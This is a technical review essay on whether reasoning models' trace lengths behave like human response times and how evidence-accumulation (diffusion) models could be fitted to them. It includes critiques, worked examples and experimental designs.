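The best-known evidence for trace length as a measure comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they decided against timing the models because processing time depends more on hardware than on the model's effort on a problem.

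The problems were of seven kinds:

- arithmetic written in digits
- arithmetic written in words
- syllogisms
- formal logic problems
- relational reasoning, such as working out the order of several items from comparisons between pairs
- intuitive judgments about causes
- ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid

Within each kind of problem, DeepSeek-R1, the main model in the study, also tended to produce longer traces on problems that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 and ranged from about 0.3 to 0.89, depending on the kind. Across the seven kinds, the correlation between people's average time and R1's average trace length was 0.97. Both people's times and models' traces were shortest for arithmetic and longest for ARC puzzles. Five other models with public weights showed similar results.

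A correlation of 0.57 means that either measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other, which is substantial for two such different systems. The correlation of 0.97 is less informative because it rests on only seven points, and the seven kinds of problem differ in many ways besides difficulty. For example, an ARC puzzle contains far more material to take in than a sum, and this alone could lengthen both human times and traces.

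### Three letters and three replies

The journal that published the study later published three letters from critics, and de Varda and colleagues answered each one. Hu and Wang (2026) summarise the exchange in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*.

Marin Dujmović argued that similar patterns of behaviour do not show that two systems work in the same way, and drew an analogy with a bird and a car. Both take longer over longer journeys, for example, but the bird flaps its wings and the car burns fuel. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is real and needs explaining, and that their claim is about how a rational system would distribute its effort, not about the algorithm it uses. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the study does not support a claim of evidence accumulation, which is a claim about the algorithm.

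Yueqing Hu argued in a letter that reasoning traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its next words without faithfully representing the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues replied that even if a trace is unfaithful, its length can still track how much thinking a problem takes. People's spoken accounts of their own thinking are also imperfect, but psychologists do not conclude from this that response times are meaningless.

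Hu's objection is stronger if researchers want to fit a diffusion model to trace lengths. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in their traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. If a model wrote 200 tokens of such padding on every question, it would do little harm, because non-decision time in the diffusion model can absorb a constant. But if the model pads its traces more when a question looks hard, trace length will still correlate with difficulty, and the padding will appear in the fitted diffusion model as slower accumulation or a higher boundary.

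In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, on six of the original tasks at several effort settings, including one with no trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also used similar numbers of tokens to add one-digit and two-digit numbers, although people took longer to add two-digit numbers. They argue that developers train models on examples in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations, so a model may write longer traces for harder problems without needing the extra computation.

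If higher effort settings raised an accumulator's boundary, its accuracy should usually improve. This test is limited because extra time can barely raise accuracy when nearly all answers are already correct. But if a model answers just as well with no trace, the length of its trace cannot measure the time it needed to reach the answer. This is strong evidence against treating trace length as decision time on those five tasks.

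De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect what makes problems complex, including in arithmetic. They say a trivial sum like 2 + 2 may still produce some text because traces have a minimum length and grow from there as problems become harder.

### Effort settings and distillation

Hu and Wang tested whether the match between trace length and human response time depends on the effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven kinds of problem, leaving out ARC. The correlations were positive for every task, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91, and barely changed with effort. Across tasks, the correlation was about 0.89 at every setting.

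Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens among problems, and that the effort setting only limits how many it may use. But they state beforehand that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting did not change trace length, and on arithmetic it hardly did. On the other tasks, the changes in length were small compared with the differences between tasks. GPT-5's thirtyfold rise in cost suggests that other models would allow a much stronger test.

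The statistics are also inconclusive. The three comparisons between effort levels gave Bayes factors (likelihood ratios like those in the previous section) of 0.41 to 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as probable if effort made no difference as under the alternative. Someone who began with even odds should end up only about 70 per cent confident that effort made no difference.

The study's arithmetic results are more useful. People find sums harder when they involve subtraction, carrying, a third number or more digits. Hu and Wang tested whether each of these also lengthened traces, for both models, at each effort level and for sums written in digits or in words. The harder sums produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, because changing the effort level hardly changed the traces. Still, a model that wrote equally long traces for every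 sum would not produce this pattern. The result is compatible with the finding by Vankov and colleagues about one-digit and two-digit sums, since a difference can go in the same direction as the human one and still be much smaller.

Carrying slowed people reliably when the sums were written in digits (p = .007) but not when they were written in words (p = .26). Trace lengths from gpt-oss-120b followed the same pattern, which Hu and Wang treat as evidence that the model matches people in detail. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because finding a reliable effect with digits but not with words does not show that the two effects differ in size.

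Distillation provides evidence on whether models simply copy the lengths of the examples they learn from. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on traces written by a "teacher" model. Hu and four colleagues studied students whose teachers had learned by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards for correct answers. The students' traces still looked like long reasoning, but their average correlation with human response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the teachers.

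If the match came only from imitating long demonstrations, students trained to imitate should have kept more of it. The drop therefore counts against Vankov and colleagues' explanation, at least in its simplest form. It does not show that models learn to accumulate evidence through reinforcement learning, and some of the match remains after imitation alone, with a correlation of 0.34. Part of the drop may also come from differences in ability, since students are often smaller than their teachers.

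### New tasks

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, looked for a match between human and model effort on problems whose difficulty is hard to recognise from their form. A model might learn that certain forms of syllogism are hard and write more whenever it sees them. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence, so the form of a problem gives fewer clues to its difficulty. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether the better explanation is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

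Arthur timed 120 people on 160 such problems, with each person seeing 40. People took much longer on longer problems (a correlation of 0.67), so Arthur removed the effect of problem length before comparing people with models. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but was instructed to think step by step, reached 0.20. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, reached 0.33, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Reasoning models may match people better than ordinary language models do, but this experiment was too small to establish that R1 matches people better than V3 does.

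Arthur also found that single runs understate the match. The main analysis used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. When Arthur instead sampled 25 answers to each problem from gpt-oss-20b and averaged the trace lengths, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The estimate became stable after 19 runs for gpt-oss-20b, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 8 for R1. Psychologists get the same benefit from averaging the times of many participants.

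*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) extended the comparison to judgments with no correct answer. In the study, 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which one more clearly broke a hate speech policy. Davidson varied the difficulty by changing the slurs in the posts. If only one post contained a racist slur, the choice was usually easy, but if both contained the same slur, people had to decide on some other basis. People took 31 per cent longer when the slurs were the same, and the traces of six reasoning models were between 51 and 306 per cent longer. Three of the models were closed, which shows that a token count is enough for this kind of study.

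For individual decisions, the correlation between people's times and trace lengths was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson grouped the pairs by the types of slur they contained and compared the averages, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging out noise could produce a difference this large. Suppose that the combination of slur types accounts for 5 per cent of the variance in people's times and 50 per cent of the variance in trace lengths, and the rest is unrelated noise. The correlation for individual decisions would then be 0.16. With 28 combinations and about 970 decisions in each, the correlation between averages would be 0.99. High correlations between averages therefore show that people and models respond to the same broad features, but they do not make it possible to predict from a particular trace how long a particular person will take.

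The match does not extend to every task. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used invented words that follow Italian spelling patterns. In one experiment, people and models saw a real word such as "alcolismo" and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer in meaning. The number of reasoning tokens that R1 and o4-mini used had no consistent relationship with how difficult people found the items.

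One likely reason is that the models were not responding to the same features as people. When the options were invented words, R1 and o4-mini did not agree with people significantly more often than chance, while a much simpler program that compares fragments of spelling agreed with people 66 per cent of the time. Noise may also have hidden a weak relationship, because Chen and colleagues ran each item only three times per condition, fewer than the 8 to 19 runs that Arthur needed for stable estimates. A model's timing seems to match a person's only if both find the same things hard, which researchers can check by comparing their choices before comparing their times.

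### Reverse inference from long responses

Even a reliable measure of time does not show what the time was spent on. Inferring a mental process from a measurement, such as a long response time, is called reverse inference, and it fails if other processes would have produced the same measurement.

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) examined a prominent example in *Rethinking Fast and Slow Based on a Critique of Reaction-Time Reverse Inference*. Some psychologists had observed that people who shared money decided faster than people who kept it, and concluded that generosity is intuitive while selfishness takes deliberation. Krajbich and colleagues pointed out that people also decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. If most people in an experiment clearly prefer sharing, those who keep the money will tend to have been nearly undecided. By changing the choices on offer, the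 researchers could reproduce, remove or reverse the original pattern. Once they accounted for strength of preference, neither kind of choice was systematically faster.

The urn game shows why the longest responses can come from having almost no evidence. If both urns are secretly 50/50, a player who needs a lead of 8 takes 64 draws on average, compared with 37 for the 60/40 urns, and the final answer is no better than a coin toss. The player follows the same rule in both games, so the extra draws don't mean the player is thinking harder.

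The same ambiguity affects Davidson's results. People and models took longest when the two posts were similarly offensive, which is also when the evidence for either choice was weakest. Davidson attributes the extra time to people and models turning to other considerations, such as replies and numbers of likes. These came up more often in summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces when both posts contained the same slur. This is better evidence of weighing than length alone, though mentioning a consideration does not show that it affected the choice.

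The problem also arises in a more sensitive setting, the Implicit Association Test. Test-takers sort words or pictures to either side of a screen as fast as they can. In one round, they sort White people and good things to one side and Black people and bad things to the other. In the next round, the pairings switch, and people are usually slower. Psychologists interpret the difference in speed as a sign of which associations come to mind more easily.

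*When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes a test that Lee and Lai developed for reasoning models. They told a model how to categorise words, gave it a word and counted the reasoning tokens it used before answering. The models used more tokens on information that went against common stereotypes than on information that fitted them. Lai writes that "more reasoning tokens means more effort" and that counting them is a way to start learning what happens inside a model.

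The result shows that stereotypes affect how models process a task, which a check of their final answers could miss. It doesn't show what the extra tokens are for. The model may have a weaker association to rely on and so take longer to settle on an answer. It may also restate and double-check an instruction that is unusual in ordinary text, or comment on the stereotype itself. None of these requires the model to weigh reasons for and against an answer. For models with public traces, researchers could count the tokens spent on each activity. They could also test equally unusual pairings unrelated to social groups to measure how much of the difference comes from unfamiliarity.

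Repeated sampling helps with the problem of weak preference. Researchers can run each question about twenty times to estimate its average trace length and how the answers split, then compare questions with the same split. If the system accumulates evidence, a longer trace at the same split would suggest weaker evidence combined with a higher boundary, as with the careful player in the urn game. Measuring evidence strength and boundary height separately requires a fitted model.

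## Fitting a diffusion model to choices and trace lengths

Fitting a diffusion model to a system's answers and trace lengths gives separate estimates of drift rate, boundary and non-decision time. The simplest version takes four lines of arithmetic. It also returns plausible numbers for systems that don't accumulate evidence, so most of the work is checking the estimates.

### The equations

In the diffusion model, the decision variable x changes from moment to moment according to

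dx = v dt + s dW

Over a short time dt, x changes by v dt + s dW, where v is the drift rate and s dW is a random amount. The random amounts average zero, and s sets their typical size. *Divide-and-conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a form in which the process stops with one answer when x reaches a and with the other when x reaches 0. The boundary parameter a is therefore the distance between the two stopping points. The response time is the time x takes to reach one of them plus the non-decision time.

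Suppose that a corresponds to the correct answer and that x starts halfway, at a/2. The probability P of a correct answer and the mean decision time are then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−av/s²))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × (2P − 1)

We can check the formulas against the urn game. A required lead of 8 puts the boundaries 16 apart, and with 60/40 urns v is 0.2 and s² is 0.96. The formulas then give 96.6 per cent accuracy and 37 draws, and the exact figures are 96.2 per cent and 37. The accuracies differ slightly because the lead changes in whole balls rather than continuously.

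The data don't determine the scale of x. Doubling v, a and s together leaves every prediction unchanged, so researchers set s to a constant and estimate the other parameters. Many psychologists set s to 0.1 and others set it to 1, so drift rates from two studies may not be on the same scale.

### Why the parameters vary between trials

Laming and Ratcliff let the starting point and the drift rate vary between trials because the basic model cannot produce errors that are faster or slower than correct answers. The urn game shows why this variation lets the model produce such errors.

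Suppose that half the urns are 60/40 and half are 55/45, and that the player always waits for a lead of 8. Right answers then take 45 draws on average, and wrong answers take 50. Within either kind of urn, wrong answers are no slower on average than right ones, but the 55/45 urns take longer and account for about four in five of the mistakes. Variation in drift rate between trials makes errors slower in a diffusion model for the same reason.

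Now suppose that every urn is 60/40, but the player starts each game with a hunch that counts as four balls and is wrong half the time. Wrong answers take 20 draws on average and right ones take 33, because nearly all the mistakes come from games that began halfway to the wrong answer.

The full diffusion model allows both kinds of variation, and also lets non-decision time vary and the starting point favour one answer. It has seven parameters instead of three, and it can fit errors that are slower than correct answers, faster, or equally fast. A researcher who looks at the errors before deciding which kinds of variation to include can no longer use the speed of those errors to refute the model.

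Pooling questions of different difficulty also produces slow errors. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data of de Varda and colleagues, including a set of 400 ARC-style puzzles. For the four reasoning models with the most data, traces were 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations longer on a logarithmic scale for wrong answers than for right ones. People's response times barely differed. Mixing easy and hard puzzles would push the models' results in this direction, so Wang also compared attempts at the same puzzle. The models' traces were still longer on failed attempts, whereas people spent longer on successful ones.

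But the data include only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between one model's success and another's failure. It cannot show whether a single model writes more when it is about to be wrong.

### What data a fit needs

To fit a diffusion model to a reasoning model, a researcher has to run the same question many times under the same settings. Greedy decoding is unsuitable because it produces essentially the same trace every time. Wu and colleagues say that fitting usually requires tens to hundreds of trials per condition. They also point out that the diffusion model assumes trials are independent. If each run starts a new conversation, language models can meet this assumption more easily than people, who get tired and remember earlier questions.

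The diffusion model has two boundaries, so each question must have two options. For four-option questions, researchers need a different model, such as one in which each option has its own accumulator and the first to reach its threshold determines the choice.

The runs must also include errors. At an accuracy of 95 per cent, 200 runs yield about ten wrong answers, which is barely enough to estimate how long errors take. A question the system always gets right is no use, because the formulas then put no upper limit on the boundary.

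Researchers should report how many runs hit a token limit or ended without a usable answer. Leaving these runs out may remove the longest traces, which best separate drift from boundary. There can be many such runs. Wang could score only 119 of gpt-oss-20b's answers to the 400 puzzles.

### A worked example

The EZ-diffusion model is a simplified version that drops all variation between trials and assumes a starting point halfway between the boundaries. It needs only the accuracy P and the mean M and variance V of the response times for correct answers. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, give its equations with s = 1. For an accuracy above one half, they amount to

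L = ln(P / (1 − P))

v = [L × (P²L − PL + P − ½) / V]^(1/4)

a = L / v

non-decision time = M − (a / 2v) × (2P − 1)

Suppose a reasoning model answers a two-option question correctly in 80 per cent of runs. Its traces, measured in hundreds of tokens, have a mean length of 9 and a variance of 16. (These figures are invented.) L is ln 4, or 1.386. The expression in square brackets comes to 0.00677, and its fourth root gives a drift rate of 0.287. Dividing 1.386 by 0.287 gives a boundary of 4.83. The mean decision time is 5.05, which leaves a non-decision time of 3.95.

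On this reading, the model uses an average of 505 tokens for deciding and 395 for everything else. Each hundred tokens of deciding provides about as much evidence as drawing two balls from the 60/40 urns.

Changing the unit of trace length multiplies the variance by the square of the conversion factor. *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, a web page with an online calculator, warns users about this for conversions from milliseconds to seconds. Here, converting from hundreds of tokens to single tokens gives a mean of 900 and a variance of 160,000. Someone who multiplied the variance by 100 instead of 10,000 would get a non-decision time of about 850 tokens instead of 395, and nothing in the output would look wrong.

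### Why the estimates are not a test

The calculation estimates three parameters from three statistics, so it always reproduces those statistics exactly. Any process with the same accuracy, mean and variance produces the same estimates.

A program could use a random number generator to pick the right answer with probability 0.8, then toss a coin and write 500 tokens of filler for heads or 1,300 for tails. Its trace lengths would have a mean of 900 tokens and a standard deviation of 400, as in the worked example. EZ-diffusion would therefore assign it a drift rate of 0.287, a boundary of 4.83 and a non-decision time of 395 tokens, although the program accumulates no evidence and picks its answer before it writes anything.

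A negative non-decision time, which is impossible, is almost the only sign in the formulas' output that something is wrong. At 80 per cent accuracy, the estimate is negative whenever the standard deviation of the trace lengths is more than about four-fifths of the mean. A single bad run can cause this. If one trace in a hundred gets stuck in a loop and runs to 10,000 tokens, the estimated drift rate in the worked example falls from 0.287 to 0.18, and the non-decision time becomes −258 tokens. *Comparing Eight Parameter Estimation Methods for the Ratcliff Diffusion Model* describes the same weakness in human data, where lapses of attention and fast guesses inflate the variance.

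EZ-diffusion is still a reasonable measurement tool once other evidence has established that the diffusion model applies. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, 17 teams analysed 14 sets of human data without knowing which aspect of behaviour the organisers had manipulated in each. Many of the simpler methods identified the manipulation as accurately as the complex ones. However, trace lengths lack the decades of successful tests that already supported applying the model to human response times.

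### Checks that could fail

Researchers can test the model against the full distribution of trace lengths, as they do with people's response times. With the estimates from the worked example, a tenth of traces should be shorter than about 540 tokens, half shorter than about 780, and a tenth longer than about 1,420. One in a hundred should be longer than 2,330, and none should be shorter than 395. The coin-tossing program doesn't fit this distribution, because it only writes 500 or 1,300 tokens.

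This kind of check can expose a wrong assumption. Malaiya (2023) simulated response times from a process whose drift rate changed during the trial, as it might when someone works through a problem in stages, and fitted a diffusion model with a constant rate. The fitted model matched the mean response times well but not the variance. This mismatch would not have appeared with EZ-diffusion, which matches the variance by construction.

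A single diffusion process produces trace lengths with one peak, so two peaks would also count against it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found peaks at about 1,000 and 3,000 tokens when DeepSeek-R1 read ordinary sentences used as controls for trickier ones. Those lengths come from many different prompts, so the peaks may only reflect two kinds of prompt. Two peaks in repeated runs of one prompt would be much harder to reconcile with a single diffusion process.

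EZ-diffusion is also the wrong model if the distributions of trace lengths differ between right and wrong answers, though the full diffusion model may still fit if the researcher specified the relevant variation beforehand.

A stricter test is to fit the model to some conditions and predict the results in others. The table shows how changing the parameters would affect the worked example.

| Change to the worked example | Accuracy | Mean length (tokens) | Standard deviation (tokens) |
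|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 900 | 400 |
| Boundary halved | 67% | 535 | 114 |
| Drift rate halved | 67% | 956 | 455 |
| 200 more non-decision tokens | 80% | 1,100 | 400 |
| Boundary and drift rate both halved | 59% | 539 | 118 |

Halving the boundary and halving the drift rate have the same effect on accuracy but very different effects on trace length. A researcher could estimate the lower boundary from easy questions with a request for brevity, and the lower drift rate from hard questions without one. These two estimates determine the model's predictions for hard questions with a request for brevity, with no parameters left to adjust. In the example, the model predicts 59 per cent accuracy and traces of about 540 tokens.

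This prediction depends on selective influence, the requirement that a manipulation change only the parameter it targets. In human experiments, stimulus difficulty should change only the drift rate, and instructions to be fast or accurate should change only the boundary. According to *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination*, making the response physically harder to produce should change only the non-decision time. For a reasoning model, researchers could vary how lopsided the evidence is, ask for a shorter or more careful answer, or have the model copy a fixed passage before starting the problem.

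People do not fully meet this requirement. In three memory experiments, *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* found that every manipulation had a large effect on its target parameter but also affected others. According to *Vision for the blind*, the hardest violation to explain is that instructions to hurry can lower the estimated drift rate (the quality of the evidence) as well as the boundary (the amount of evidence required). *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* tested 20 people for 5,000 trials each, at five levels of emphasis on speed, and found patterns that changes in the boundary alone cannot produce.

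Psychologists tolerate small side effects in people, so a small side effect in a language model would not rule out accumulation. It would be reasonable to expect a large change in the target parameter and much smaller changes in the others. Whoever fits the diffusion model should also not know which manipulation produced which data, as in the exercise with the 17 teams.

### What a request for brevity changes

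Asking a reasoning model to be brief is the obvious way to lower its boundary. If the request changes only the boundary, the model should stop sooner and make more mistakes, but evidence should build up at the same rate until it stops. To measure that rate, a researcher has to examine traces before they finish.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) cut off pairs of runs on the same question at the same number of tokens and read the model's preferred answer from its reasoning so far. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 500 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Swapping in reasoning from a different question lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points, so the answers did depend on the reasoning. They did not fit a diffusion model, so what follows about boundaries and drift rates is an interpretation of their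 results.

If brevity lowers only the boundary, an unfinished brief run should be slightly less accurate than an unfinished ordinary run of the same length, because a brief run with strong evidence would already have stopped.

One prompt for Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, contained instructions to be concise and stay within a stated number of tokens. It shortened typical traces by 12 to 17 per cent. At matched lengths, accuracy differed by −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and −0.9 to +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro, so there is little reason to think that the drift rate changed.

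However, a lower boundary should also reduce accuracy. At the longest limit, 16,384 tokens, when nearly all the MMLU-Pro runs had finished, accuracy was instead 0.1 points higher with the prompt than without it. In the worked example, lowering the boundary enough to shorten traces by 15 per cent would reduce accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent. Reliably detecting a loss of that size takes more than 1,800 runs per condition, so a small experiment could easily miss it. But the prompt may instead have shortened the non-decision time, by removing tokens that were not contributing to the decision.

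*Reasoning Shift* (2026) makes this explanation more plausible. When researchers gave a reasoning model mathematics problems as part of a long input, the part of the trace before the first candidate answer shrank by 12 per cent and the part after it by 36 per cent. A fit to the total length would combine a small change in reaching an answer with a larger change in checking it. Researchers can reduce this problem by also fitting the length up to the first candidate answer.

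The size of the stated token limit had little effect. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased Qwen's median trace length on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Researchers therefore cannot vary the boundary height for this model by stating different limits.

Another prompt asked Qwen to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer. On MMLU-Pro, the median trace fell from 1,083 to 679 tokens, and accuracy at the 512-token cut-off rose from 59.7 to 63.5 per cent. Some of this gain came from runs that had already finished. But among the 2,476 pairs in which neither run had finished, the brief runs were 2.7 points more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 5.0), which a change in the boundary alone cannot explain.

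The drift rate may have risen, or Qwen may have expressed the same reasoning in fewer words. If a model wrote the same reasoning in 20 per cent fewer tokens, with the same accuracy, EZ-diffusion would give a drift rate 12 per cent higher, a boundary 11 per cent lower and a non-decision time 20 per cent shorter. Counting reasoning steps instead of tokens could reveal such a change in wording. The prompt may also have led Qwen to write down a provisional answer sooner, which would help any method that reads answers from unfinished traces.

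The effort settings of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b came closest to behaving like a boundary. Answers from low- and medium-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than answers from high-effort runs cut off at the same length. This gap can arise without faster accumulation at low effort, because an accumulator stops when its evidence is strong, whereas the cut-off interrupts the high-effort run at an arbitrary moment. In the worked example, answers are 80 per cent accurate when the system stops at its own boundary. A run with the same drift rate and a much higher boundary, cut off at the same lengths, would be right only about 72 per cent of the time.

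The observed gap is larger than these 8 points, but the benchmark questions had up to ten options, so two-choice figures are only a rough guide. The pairs in which neither run had finished after 512 tokens give a fairer comparison. In those pairs, the differences between effort levels were small and went in both directions, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. High effort could also reach higher accuracy when allowed to finish. A higher boundary with the same drift rate would produce both results, though the experiment could have missed a modest change in drift.

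### Published fits and current software

A literature search in December 2026 found related work but no published study that fits a diffusion model to a language model's choices and trace lengths, though the search may have missed one.

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses accuracy and trace length together. It extends item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, by estimating each language model's ability and speed and how the two are related. This can improve the ranking of language models, but the method includes no running total of evidence and no stopping rule, so it does not test whether language models accumulate evidence.

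*Thinker-DDM* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a modified diffusion process to a translation system based on language models, to imitate how human translators decide with limited resources. The system beat the alternatives tested, both for languages with plenty of training data and for languages with little. This is evidence that the process is useful in translation, but because the designers built it in, the result is not evidence that language models follow such a process on their own.

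Some papers apply drift-diffusion models to something other than a language model's answers and trace lengths. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* uses drift-diffusion equations to describe how the activations of eight language models change from sentence to sentence. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) fit the response times of the people whose preferences developers use to train language models.

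Researchers already have the software they need to fit these models. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove have turned EZ-diffusion into a Bayesian model that can analyse many participants at once and runs in standard statistics packages. In November, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues released CogFormerV2 (*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, 2026), a neural network trained on simulated decisions for about a day. It can estimate the parameters of billions of variants of diffusion and related models almost instantly. To use such tools on trace lengths, researchers would need to rescale their token counts to the range of times in the simulations.

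A diffusion model that can be estimated quickly may still be wrong. When Huang and colleagues used CogFormerV2 to fit a diffusion model to 72 people's judgments of whether statements were true, the fitted model tended to predict response times that were too short, with an average error of 110 milliseconds across the distribution. They suggest that the error may come from the diffusion model they specified rather than from the software.

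Suitable data are missing. Arthur's repeated sampling on abductive reasoning problems is close to what is needed, but 25 runs per problem would contain few errors unless the problem was hard. Collecting new data would take little compute. Two hundred runs of 900 tokens each come to 180,000 tokens, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash generated while assessing the home videos in the autism study.

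## Ruling out processes that fit equally well

A system's behaviour can closely fit a diffusion model even if the system does not accumulate evidence. When two different processes produce the same behavioural data, which psychologists call mimicry, a good fit of one model does not rule out the other.

### A detector that never adds anything up

In extrema detection, a system receives one noisy number at a time, with positive numbers favouring answer A and negative numbers favouring answer B. The system might answer A as soon as a single number exceeds +2.5 and B as soon as one falls below −2.5, discarding every number in between.

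Suppose A is correct and the numbers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1. Each number then has a 0.82 per cent chance of exceeding +2.5 and a 0.47 per cent chance of falling below −2.5. The system takes an average of 78 numbers to decide and is right 64 per cent of the time. If the mean rises to 0.3, it takes an average of 61 numbers and is right 84 per cent of the time. Better evidence therefore makes the system faster and more accurate, as it would an accumulator.

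The detector's wrong answers also take as long as its right ones, as in the simplest diffusion model. Suppose it spends 100 time steps on other things, so that its average times are 178 and 161. A diffusion model whose drift rate is proportional to the mean of the numbers can reproduce both accuracies and both average times almost exactly, with only three adjustable parameters. But two of its estimates would be badly wrong, with the non-decision time at 74 steps instead of 100 and the evidence at about a quarter of its true strength.

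Extrema detection uses evidence inefficiently. An accumulator receiving the weaker evidence would need only about eight numbers to be right 64 per cent of the time, so the detector can match an accumulator's performance only if it receives much better evidence. But someone who sees only the choices and how long they took usually has no independent measure of how good the evidence is.

### Which experiments separate the strategies

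Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, simulated three strategies in the kinds of experiment psychologists use most. The strategies were integration, which sums the evidence, extrema detection, and snapshot, which answers from a single sample taken at a random moment.

When the stimulus lasted a fixed time, all three strategies could produce the same accuracy. They also produced the same flat integration kernel, which seems to show that evidence from every moment counted equally. The snapshot strategy uses only one moment on each trial, but that moment differs between trials, so the kernel averaged over many trials is flat.

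When the stimulus duration varied, accuracy rose with duration for all three processes. An integrator improves because it averages out more noise. The other two improve because they guess less often, since a longer stimulus is less likely to end before they find a usable sample.

Letting the simulated participants answer when ready made it possible to identify the snapshot strategy, whose response times do not depend on difficulty, but not extrema detection. An extrema detector's waiting times follow an exponential distribution, in which the shortest times are the most common, unlike in human data. When Stine and colleagues added normally distributed non-decision times, however, the total response times had the shape seen in human data, with a peak near the fast end and a long slow tail.

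Extrema detection could not be ruled out because the researcher could adjust both the quality of the evidence and the non-decision time to make it fit. Stine and colleagues therefore designed an experiment that constrained both. Six people judged the direction of moving dots. In some blocks they answered when ready, and in others the dots vanished after a random time. Since the dots were the same, the quality of evidence in each model had to be the same for both kinds of block. In a separate task, all the dots moved together and people responded as fast as they could without making mistakes. This task required almost no decision time, so the response times gave a direct estimate of non-decision time, between 0.33 and 0.42 seconds.

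With these constraints, extrema detection failed at least one test for every participant. Three people's data strongly supported integration with little or no loss of evidence. Two others seemed to integrate with a leak, losing evidence over a little less than a second, and no model satisfactorily explained the sixth person's data. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* later tested the same competing models, including a version of extrema detection whose threshold could differ at every position in the sequence, and favoured integration.

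Very strong evidence is useful in such tests because the strategies differ most when evidence is strong. If the numbers in the earlier example had a mean of 1, the detector would need an average of 15 of them. Suppose the researcher already knew the non-decision time, and a diffusion model matched both the detector's accuracy and its average of 78 numbers on the weakest evidence. That model would predict an average of 28 numbers on the strong evidence.

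Researchers could copy this design with a reasoning model by letting it finish its trace on some runs, as people answer when ready, and cutting the trace off after a set number of tokens on others, as the dots vanish. A diffusion model fitted to the finished runs would then have to predict accuracy at each cut-off with the same drift rate. Researchers could estimate the non-decision time from questions in the same format with obvious answers, though a model may write less of everything, including text unrelated to the decision, when a question is trivial.

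Some tasks also limit how accurate a system can be with one piece of evidence. In the 60/40 urn game, a player who judges by a single ball cannot be right more than 60 per cent of the time, so anyone who does better must be using several balls. They may still not be keeping a running total, because a player who waits for three balls of the same colour in a row and names the matching urn is right 73 per cent of the time.

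### How much freedom the model has

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, proved that two accumulator models can match any pattern of choices and response times exactly if researchers may choose any form for the variation in accumulation rate between trials. The two are the diffusion model and its main competitor, the linear ballistic accumulator, in which each option has its own total that rises in a straight line until one total reaches the threshold.

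The coin-tossing program from the previous section picks the right answer 80 per cent of the time and then writes either 500 or 1,300 tokens of filler. Suppose a linear ballistic accumulator has a threshold of 1,300, and the winning total rises by 2.6 per token in half the trials and by 1 per token in the rest. That total reaches the threshold after 500 or 1,300 tokens. If the right answer's total wins in 80 per cent of trials at each speed, the model reproduces the program's behaviour perfectly, even though the program accumulates no evidence.

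Jones and Dzhafarov conclude that the models' predictions come from assumptions about the shape of the variation, which most researchers had treated as technical details. Requiring each manipulation to change only its own parameter makes the models restrictive in only one case, when instructions to be fast or accurate are assumed not to change the rate of accumulation. They call that assumption theoretically questionable, and the previous section's proposal to lower a reasoning model's boundary by asking for brevity relies on it.

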